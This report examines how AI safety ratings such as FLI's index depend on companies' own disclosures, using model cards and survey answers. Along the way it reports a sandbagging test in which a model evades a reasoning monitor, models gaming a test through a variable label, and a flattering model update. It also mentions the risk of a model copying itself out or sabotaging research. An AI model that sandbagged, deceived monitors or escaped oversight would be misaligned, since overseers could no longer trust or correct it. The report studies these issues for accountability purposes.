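# How far AI company safety ratings depend on what the companies disclose

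## Who grades AI companies on safety, and what evidence do they use?

An AI safety rating is a published grade or score that an outside group gives an AI company for its safety practices or for keeping its commitments. The rated companies build large general-purpose models, and include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The graders are mostly nonprofits and university researchers. They split safety into indicators, which are single questions such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They then gather evidence on each company and use it to set the grade or score.

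The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to put pressure on AI companies to be safer, because competition may reward them for putting profit before safety. If everyone can see and compare safety practices, a bad grade does some damage to a company's reputation. This can only work if companies with better grades act more safely. But most of what graders know about a company's conduct comes from self-disclosure, meaning information the company itself chose to release.

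### The graders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It has published four editions of its index of AI company safety since 2024, the latest in July 2026. The index covers more topics than the other ratings here, from tests for dangerous capabilities to lobbying and military contracts.

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run a narrower rating, which covers only how much companies tell the public about their training data, their models and how people use them. The December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. ("Foundation model" means a general-purpose model, and CRFM is Stanford's research centre for them.) IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for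 last with 14.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates the safety policies that companies publish, and last updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers what the leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks and was last updated in September 2025.

Other graders start with the promises companies have made. A 2025 scorecard covers the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading companies also pledged to write policies for evaluating and managing severe risks, and FLI tracks that pledge as one indicator in its index.

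These ratings share some of their questions and evidence. FLI takes its questions about safety policies, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, though its own reviewers do the scoring. It also builds on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and uses two sets of model tests from the Stanford centre that helps run the transparency index. Two ratings may therefore agree because they rely on the same evidence.

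### What companies publish, and why graders depend on it

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model card is a document a company publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Longer ones are called system cards and can exceed a hundred pages.

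OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" and a "Critical" level of dangerous capability in areas such as biology and hacking, and the GPT-5.5 system card describes the tests used to decide the model's level. In one test, the model answers three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and OpenAI compares its score with that of 12 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI rated the model High but below Critical for biology. Apart from some outside testing, OpenAI set the levels, ran the tests and wrote up the results.

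Graders also send questionnaires to learn what companies have not published. FLI emailed its 2026 survey of 35 questions to nine companies on 20 April, and five returned it. The largest group of questions is about whistleblowing policies, and others cover outside testing before release and the use of new models inside the company. The Stanford group asks for more than FLI does, requesting a report from each company on all the transparency indicators. If a company declines, the researchers compile the report from public sources.

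Graders work with this material because they have no right to enter a company's premises or demand its records. FLI cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also drops questions that no outsider could answer, such as how much a company invests in protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Stanford University (2025) attributed the differences in openness mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

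An auditor with legal backing would have access that no grader has. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and hand over whatever the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish under the law. The law will also make a redacted copy of each audit public. The White House wants auditors sooner. Its SI Force ("super intelligence") has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

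### How FLI arrived at its July 2026 grades

FLI first chose nine companies, based on the model rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, as of 11 April 2026, and on who was still investing in new frontier models. It also made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. France's Mistral was new to the list. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, stayed on it although it had no model in the top ten at the time.

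The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms (9): how the models do on safety benchmarks, plus privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the published policy.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
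- Governance & Accountability (4): legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, and the company's stance on regulation.

FLI's staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and laid it out in grading sheets, with a table for each indicator and a column for each company. They added a summary of Chinese law for the Chinese companies, because firms in China make fewer voluntary commitments and answer more to regulators.

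Seven reviewers received the sheets on the day the evidence closed. Most are academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and they graded only the domains in their own field. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain, rather than scoring each indicator, and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. FLI describes the grades in words. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. FLI converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale (A is 4.0, F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averages the six domains into an overall score.

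Because the indicators have no fixed weights, nobody can recompute a domain grade from them. FLI also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or disagreed sharply. The domains count equally, so the four indicators of Existential Safety together affect the total as much as the ten of Information Sharing. No company got more than a D+ in Existential Safety, so this equal weighting lowers the totals of the leading companies quite a bit. FLI says it gives the subject this prominence because planning for such risks is a pressing need that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address.

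The table sets the overall results beside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 |
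| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated |

FLI prints OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its tables but as a C+ in the text of its results. The C is probably the intended grade, because a C+ usually starts at 2.3 and every other letter in the table fits a rule of rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 stays a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 falls just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives OpenAI a C. If that is the right grade, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell by only 0.03 points. FLI added a reviewer and two indicators between the two editions, and either change could move an average by that much. No change of that size could close the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

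### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence in the sheets comes from the companies themselves, through frameworks, model cards, research papers, blog posts, and executives' statements in interviews or before legislatures. FLI used these primary sources rather than secondary reporting wherever it could. The Risk Assessment sheets rely almost entirely on them, and many entries summarize a system card and cite its page numbers.

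Companies' survey answers fill some of the gaps. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The same table lists "No public mention" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, so it is unclear whether their models had such testing.

Four of the 37 indicators are results on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Outside groups maintain these benchmarks, so a company cannot write this evidence itself. One is HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford that measures, among other things, how well a model resists "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to bypass its safeguards). Scores can run from 0 to 1, and in May 2026 they ranged from 0.98 for Alibaba's Qwen to 0.67 for Mistral's model. Meta's flagship, Muse Spark, has no result on any of the four benchmarks. For some other companies, the benchmarks and the documents cover different models. xAI's overall grade,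 for example, combines Risk Assessment sheets on Grok 4.1 with benchmark results for Grok 4.3.

Journalism and lawsuits supply information that companies would rather not publish. FLI credits investigative reporters with revealing undisclosed practices, and its reviewers cited court cases when they graded Current Harms. One is the suit by the family of Adam Raine, who allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Another is a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety. The jury finding is stronger evidence because the jury heard both sides, while a complaint gives only one side's account. This kind of evidence probably hurts companies with many users and a lot of press attention the most. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that no whistleblower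 incidents had come to light at these companies.

### Openness, policy and practice

A rating can measure a company's openness (how much it tells the public), its stated policy (the quality of what it says it will do), or its actual practice (what it does and how its models behave once people use them). A company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might publish a weak policy in full, or test its models very carefully without disclosing the results.

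The transparency index measures openness and SaferAI's ratings measure policy. FLI's index covers both, as well as conduct. Its whistleblowing section has separate indicators for how much of a company's policy the public can see, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. FLI's reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that bars someone from criticising the company) and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

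Elsewhere, the grades mix openness, policy and practice, and all three count toward one overall average, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without changing how it works. On the Future of Life Institute's web page, under improvements that would take "relatively modest effort", the first recommendation for Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral is to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. Doing so arguably deserves credit, since outsiders can hold a company to a text once it is public. But the credit is for openness and policy, and a reader who sees only the overall grade may well mistake it for a measure of practice.

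Risk Assessment is the hardest domain to classify as either practice or openness. FLI says it covers assessments that companies have carried out, not commitments they have stated. But one of its six indicators measures openness, by grading how clearly a company explains its methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The evidence for the others comes mostly from model cards and survey answers, so the reviewers grade practice as the company reports it. FLI concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. Mistral got an F in this domain, and its column in the sheets contains no sign of a safety test, an outside evaluator or a bug bounty. The column would look the same whether Mistral ran no tests or ran them and published nothing.

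## What can a published policy or model card prove?

From an empty column like Mistral's, a reader learns almost nothing about the company's testing. A full column is more useful, but how useful depends on what the reader wants to conclude from it. Take a company with a published policy of testing its models for the ability to help make biological weapons. Someone who says that this company "tests for bioweapons risk" could mean any of five things, each harder to establish than the one before it:

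1. The company has published a document about such tests.
2. In the document, the company promises to run them.
3. The company says it has run them.
4. The company really did run them, in the way it describes.
5. The tests made a disaster less likely.

An outsider can read a published policy or model card to confirm that it exists and learn what the company promises and what it says it did. The outsider has to read carefully, because a promise can come with exceptions. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

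A model card can't prove that the company ran the tests as described. To check, an outsider would need the model's raw answers, a witness, or enough access to run the tests again. A detailed account makes it more likely that the tests took place, since inventing one would require many employees to keep quiet, and a false statement can bring legal penalties. But companies in other industries have faked their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting AI tests, cites Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions data for its diesel cars.

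Promises to publish are an exception, because the published document itself shows whether the company kept them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI promised to share more details of its safety testing in the system card at launch. The card came out with the model, so anyone can see that OpenAI kept its promise, though a promise of "more details" is easy to keep.

Even the company can't easily tell whether the tests made a disaster less likely. A test lowers the risk only if a bad result leads the company to act, for instance by holding the model back or adding safeguards that work.

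### A biology test in the GPT-6 Astra system card

The policy behind this test is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a post about Astra, dates the first version to December 2023. OpenAI has also promised, in a passage that McCaslin and colleagues quote, to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each category of risk and its reasoning for releasing a model.

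OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the company's account of what it did. A model reaches the framework's High level in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI suspects that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up in the lab and rarely write down). To test for this, it worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write 60 multiple-choice questions covering all five stages of creating a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's 80% threshold.

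However, Astra refused many of the questions or gave only a partial, "safe" answer. If all of those count as successes, its score is 90.00%. On a single run, these percentages would mean that Astra got 38 questions right and 6 wrong, and avoided 16. It needed 10 more right answers to reach the threshold of 48, so the result depends on how many of the 16 it could have answered correctly. Blind guessing would have added about 4.

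OpenAI counts all 16 refused questions as successes, which is the cautious choice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested a pre-release version of Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Astra also passed two of the other three tests for the High level, and OpenAI, as a precaution, treats it as High.

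A reader who wants to judge the tacit-knowledge test would still look in vain for several things in the card's text:

| | What OpenAI reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 unpublished questions with four options each | A sample question |
| Effort to draw out the ability | One general statement for all capability tests, that it tried various methods | The prompts, tools and effort for this test |
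| Score | 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals count as successes | The number of runs |
| Threshold | 80%, a "consensus expert baseline" | How many experts there were, and who |
| Conclusion | High, as a precaution | Which later findings would change it |

Some of these gaps are small. With 60 questions, each one is worth 1.7 points, so luck could move the score a little if OpenAI ran the test only once. The testers' effort to draw out the ability matters more, because a model can look weak when they haven't tried hard enough. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling its results a lower bound on what the model might do.

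Perhaps the most useful missing number is the score of a "helpful-only" Astra, a version without the usual refusals. It would have shown how many of the 16 avoided questions the model could answer. OpenAI reports helpful-only scores for several of its Critical-level tests, but the text has none for this test.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI ran the test as described by repeating it, because the questions are private. The closest available check uses a different test, a set of virology questions that both OpenAI and SecureBio used. SecureBio's score for the pre-release version was 57.8%, and OpenAI's own figures for Astra come to about 60% if refusals are left out in the same way. The similar scores make the rest of OpenAI's biology results somewhat more believable, but readers rely on OpenAI's card for SecureBio's score too.

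A company can publish its test results in good faith and still understate a model's danger if it fails to notice that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it held back on the biology tests.

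The test probably did little to make anyone safer. OpenAI had already rated the earlier GPT-5.5 as High, and Astra's result was similar to those of past models. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because models may have reached its ceiling. The safeguards that come with a High rating may well reduce the risk, and the card has a lot of evidence that Astra resists attempts to get around its refusals. But nobody can tell from a card published on release day whether fewer people will come close to building a weapon.

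Much more depends on OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology, meaning that it can neither help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat nor do the full engineering work without human help. OpenAI bases this on four other tests, and Astra scored below the threshold on each. In one, Astra had to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI writes that setting a threshold is difficult for three of the four tests, and that for now it relies on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case. Any reader can check that Astra scored below 0.60, but biologists would need to see the data to judge whether 0.60 is the right threshold.

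### What studies of these documents found

STREAM is a standard for how companies report benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It consists of 28 questions about what a company's report contains, such as whether it includes a sample question and answer and whether it gives the exact version of the model. Some of the questions are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test.

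*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any report. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully explained how it drew out the model's abilities, or said concretely what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong.

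Scores for individual tests were lower than this combined tally. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. The three reports were among the most detailed of the time, so the typical report was probably worse. All three came out before STREAM. The Astra card came out more than a year after STREAM, but its section on the tacit-knowledge test still lacks a sample question and a full account of the methods.

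Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a virology test in which they had to pick the single correct answer. Both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to have made no progress. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran it in a harder format, where the model must find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, but a reader had no way of knowing that the easier one might hide a difference. OpenAI used the harder format for Astra.

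Google DeepMind's report had a different gap. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with a scientist. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test the comparison is rough, because the experts had taken the harder format.)

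Which version of a model the company tested also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms, and Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A low score for a model with safeguards could mean that it lacks the ability or just that it refused to answer.

Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Publishing a single sample question, with any dangerous parts blacked out, would also help.

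The problem extends beyond biology. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Stanford group's scores, found that companies run many kinds of tests on their main models but often reveal little about their methods. Outsiders usually can't reproduce the results. The average score on the index fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 within a year, though the researchers' changes to the indicators may account for part of the drop.

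No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. If a model saw the questions in training, it may have memorised the answers, and its score will be too high. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, but safer than it is on a test of safe behaviour, which is the more worrying mistake. The Astra card reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the dangerous ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

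A model card may also contain little information about the product people use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or office work with little supervision. Nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four come with published safety tests of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. An agent can take actions that a chatbot can't, so tests of the model alone may miss some of the risk.

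Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information for each agent. Across all the agents, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of the other fields. The companies evidently know how to document a product, but they document its safety much less. The researchers write "None found" where they found no information, and "None" only where they could confirm that a feature doesn't exist.

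### What FLI has to take on trust

FLI grades companies largely on documents such as published policies and model cards. It assumes that official reports are truthful, so when a company says it ran a test, FLI accepts that it did. FLI has little choice, but the assumption helps companies that report a lot, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and not Mistral, which has reported hardly anything.

Because poor transparency and poor practice are hard to tell apart from outside, FLI chose indicators on which it could see meaningful differences between companies. This is sensible, but it lets the companies partly decide what the index measures. If none of them writes about a practice, FLI can't grade it, however important it is. FLI warns that its method may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture.

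The most serious omission is probably the security of model weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and the testing described in the model card would then protect nobody. Because companies rarely publish anything about weight security, FLI looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Those assessments cover whether a model can break into other people's computers, so a company could do them well and still be terrible at keeping intruders out of its own.

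Publishing more would only partly solve this. In the Astra card, which came out after FLI finished grading, OpenAI says it now encrypts the saved copies of the model and has tightened access to them. FLI could use that statement in its next edition, but it would again have to take OpenAI's word for it.

Elsewhere in the same report, FLI is much less trusting. It finds that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public while their companies' business decisions and lobbying suggest otherwise. It therefore calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is hard to reconcile with an index that relies so much on what companies state. FLI could reasonably reply that a promise deserves less trust than a reported numerical test result, but it can't verify the numbers either.

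### What readers can catch without access

Published documents are useful evidence because they have dates and fixed wording, so a company can't quietly change its story. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. If the companies had made these pledges only in private, outsiders would have had nothing to hold them to.

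Readers can also compare two documents from the same company. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, noticed that Anthropic had changed its threshold for the ability to help create a novel pathogen. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger argues that the new threshold is strictly harder for a model to reach, which would make "revision" the honest word. He found the mismatch without access to Anthropic, and readers can check it even if they disagree with him about the threshold.

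Comparing companies also shows what they could have disclosed. All three reports that Reed and colleagues studied include some version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its score but left out how human experts had done, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could clearly have published what it omitted, since a competitor had done so. The transparency index allows a similar comparison, because IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company did.

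Companies sometimes correct what they have published. In a change log at the front of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admits that it trained the model on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, after first writing that it had used only the public training questions. Anthropic also replaced a chart of the model's scores on those test questions with scores from a separate set that it had not used in training. OpenAI likewise revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly.

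Admissions like these are easier to believe than good news, because a company gains little by inventing mistakes. The same goes for OpenAI's statement that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. OpenAI also explains why it is retiring an old biology test, in which the model had to find the one working protein among five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some trial versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because a variable in the test software had a label containing "single_true". Outsiders would almost certainly not have found this flaw on their own.

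The companies that publish the most therefore give critics the most to check. DeepSeek has no published safety framework, so nobody can show that it has broken or reworded one.

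## How many companies answer graders' questionnaires, and what do the answers add?

Five of the nine companies returned FLI's survey in 2026, and they left almost half of the answer spaces blank. A company that publishes nothing can still answer a grader's questions. The survey would therefore be most useful for companies like DeepSeek and Mistral, whose columns in the grading sheets are nearly empty, but neither has returned it.

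### Who answers

The table shows which companies returned the survey in the last three editions of the index.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | No | No |
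| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Surveys returned | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The names for July 2025 come from *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which lists Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu AI. Fortune (2025) reported that December that five of the eight companies had answered. Cumming (2025) called the turnout "a win for transparency" in FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. xAI probably answered that one too, since FLI says 2026 was the first time xAI failed to submit.

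The response rate fell in 2026 only because FLI added Mistral to the index and Mistral didn't answer. Of the seven companies in all three editions, three answered for the first edition and five for each of the next two. Meta started answering in the same edition that xAI stopped. One company's decision changes the rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, so a rise or fall in the next edition wouldn't show a trend.

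Of the four companies that did not answer the questionnaire, only Mistral has a comment on record. It said that the index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to a story by the news agency AFP that NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told AFP that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

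Some of the questions fit open models badly. For example, FLI asks whether a company can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. But Mistral could answer the questions about whistleblowers and outside testing as easily as any other company. Z.ai also releases open models, and it has returned the survey three times in a row.

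Returning the survey earns some credit, because "survey engagement" is one of the ten indicators in FLI's Information Sharing domain. FLI's table for this indicator records only whether a company responded, so a nearly blank form looks the same there as a full one. Another indicator in the domain similarly tracks whether companies have submitted a report under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe how they manage risks. Like the survey answers, these reports are the companies' own accounts of themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, summarised them in September 2025.

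### How much of the survey they fill in

FLI tells companies that they can skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer. The 2026 survey has 35 questions and a text box for comments. (FLI's instructions give the number as 34, probably because it added a question about the independence of outside testers and didn't update the count.) FLI printed the answers in its report, and counting them gives the following totals:

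| Section | Questions | Possible answers from five companies | Answers printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 | 80 | 38 |
| Outside testing before release | 7 | 35 | 20 |
| Use of new models inside the company | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | 45 | 30 |
| Total | 35 | 175 | 94 |

So the five companies gave 54% of the possible answers. (One of the 94 is a misprint. Under OpenAI's name, FLI printed an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is Google DeepMind's model, so OpenAI's own answer to that question is missing from the table.)

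Of the 81 blanks, 44 occurred because an earlier answer let the company skip the question or meant that it didn't apply. Z.ai, for instance, had commissioned no outside tests, so it had nothing to say about how long the testers had access to its model. Companies could have answered the other 37 questions but didn't, which is 28% of the questions that applied.

Another 30 of the 44 permitted blanks came from Google DeepMind and Z.ai. Both ticked "No changes since last year" at the start of the whistleblowing section, which let each skip the other 15 questions. Google DeepMind has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in an earlier survey, and FLI used that description again in 2026.

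Z.ai seems to have had no earlier whistleblowing answers to point back to. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) shows that two of the three companies that returned the July 2025 survey answered all 16 relevant questions on whistleblowing. Z.ai, the third, was labelled "No transparency". A year later the institute still found no whistleblowing policy for it. A reader of the 2026 survey alone therefore can't tell whether the tick means that a company stands by its earlier answers or that it still hasn't given any.

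The other three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, started the whistleblowing section in 2026. At most one of them completed it, since only one answered the question about deadlines for handling a report. So FLI received more surveys than in July 2025 but fewer complete answers on whistleblowing, the topic it asks the most questions about.

The section on outside testing is the easiest to break down by company, because FLI also sorted those answers into its grading sheets. Four companies said they had commissioned tests, so they had six further questions to answer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered all six, Meta answered two, and Anthropic answered one. Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the index, referred FLI to its system cards and transparency web page instead.

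This is less evasive than it looks, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model, and FLI took several details from it. But the sheet still lists "not specified" for two points that Anthropic could have settled by ticking a few boxes: whether its testers depend on the company financially, and whether they finished before its own staff began to use the model widely.

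Companies can also answer a question without giving the information it asks for. FLI asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time staff each team has. Four companies described their teams, but only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). Outsiders would need this figure from every company to compare their investment in safety research, and publishing a rough headcount seems unlikely to do any harm.

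### What a tick can claim

Most of the questions are multiple-choice, and many of the options are complete descriptions of good practice written by FLI. A company can tick one without attaching any evidence. This makes the answers easy to compare, but companies can easily overstate their practices.

When FLI asked how independent their whistleblowing investigations are, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all ticked the strongest option, under which investigators can look into senior management and bring in outside expertise without approval. Nine questions later, FLI asked how investigators get the technical knowledge they need, and none of the three ticked the option of a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval. The answers may be compatible, for instance if investigators have the authority to hire experts but no money of their own. Still, investigators who need management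 to pay for an expert are much less independent than the first answer suggests.

Google DeepMind's answer about model versions contradicts itself. FLI asked whether companies had released the same version of their flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for having modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. In the accompanying comment, the company wrote that the changes were very minor and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them.

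Google DeepMind explains that it gives more detail in its full safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. But FLI was grading the company on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for that model the comment fits the next option on the list, that the documentation doesn't describe the changes. Anyone who counted only the ticks would credit Google DeepMind with a disclosure that, by its own account, it didn't make in that model card.

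FLI also asked companies to rate how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice. Google DeepMind ticked "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta ticked "substantially implemented", and OpenAI ticked "implementation in progress". FLI asked companies that chose the middle answer to name the parts that were still missing, but neither Anthropic nor Meta did. Each company decides for itself what counts as implementing its framework, so OpenAI might be behind the others or might judge itself more strictly.

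Z.ai made the strongest claims about emergencies. It ticked all five measures on FLI's list, including a live emergency drill in the past 12 months, a 24/7 duty roster, and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. It gave no dates or documents. FLI's report still lists "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among Z.ai's strengths, probably based on these answers, since Z.ai publishes so little.

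For the same question, OpenAI ticked only "Other" and answered in its own words. It wrote that it had used its ability to withdraw models the year before, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. This is better evidence than five ticked boxes because the withdrawal was public and readers can look it up.

Ready-made answer options can also make a policy look worse than it is. FLI asked which specific forms of retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, each whistleblowing policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI, whose policy forbids retaliation in general, objected to the wording and argued that the law already counts dismissals, demotions and pay cuts as retaliation. A company with a short, broad policy would have few boxes to tick even if its employees had the same protection as those at a company with a more detailed policy.

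An error in the questionnaire may have made some answers unclear. FLI asked about outside tests of each company's most capable public model, but the list of models printed above the questions was out of date. It named GPT-5 for OpenAI and GLM-4.6 for Z.ai, while FLI was grading GPT-5.5 and GLM-5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind named the newer models in their answers. Z.ai only ticked a box saying that it had commissioned no tests, and FLI recorded this answer under GLM-5. If Z.ai went by the printed list, its answer was about GLM-4.6.

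FLI publishes the answers in full after the grading and asks companies not to include anything confidential. Publication gives a company some reason to be truthful, since journalists, regulators and its own employees can read what it claimed. But this means the survey can't collect information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive. For example, none of the 35 questions is about the security of model weights, where detailed answers might help a thief. A grader could learn more by promising confidentiality, but readers would then have to trust the grader as well as the company.

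### What only the survey revealed

The most important answer came from OpenAI, which indicated on FLI's questionnaire that outside testers had finished after many teams inside the company began using the new model. Model cards typically describe tests done before public release, and a reader could easily assume that nobody was using the model for ordinary work before then.

OpenAI's next answer shows why the order matters. OpenAI wrote that once a model is very good at hacking, using it inside the company becomes a risk in itself, because a model inclined to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research there could plausibly succeed. OpenAI added that it monitors its internal coding agents for such behaviour. The monitoring may well catch a lot, but OpenAI both runs it and reports on it. Outside testers might have found a problem that OpenAI's staff had missed, but the model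 was already in wide use at the company by the time they tested it.

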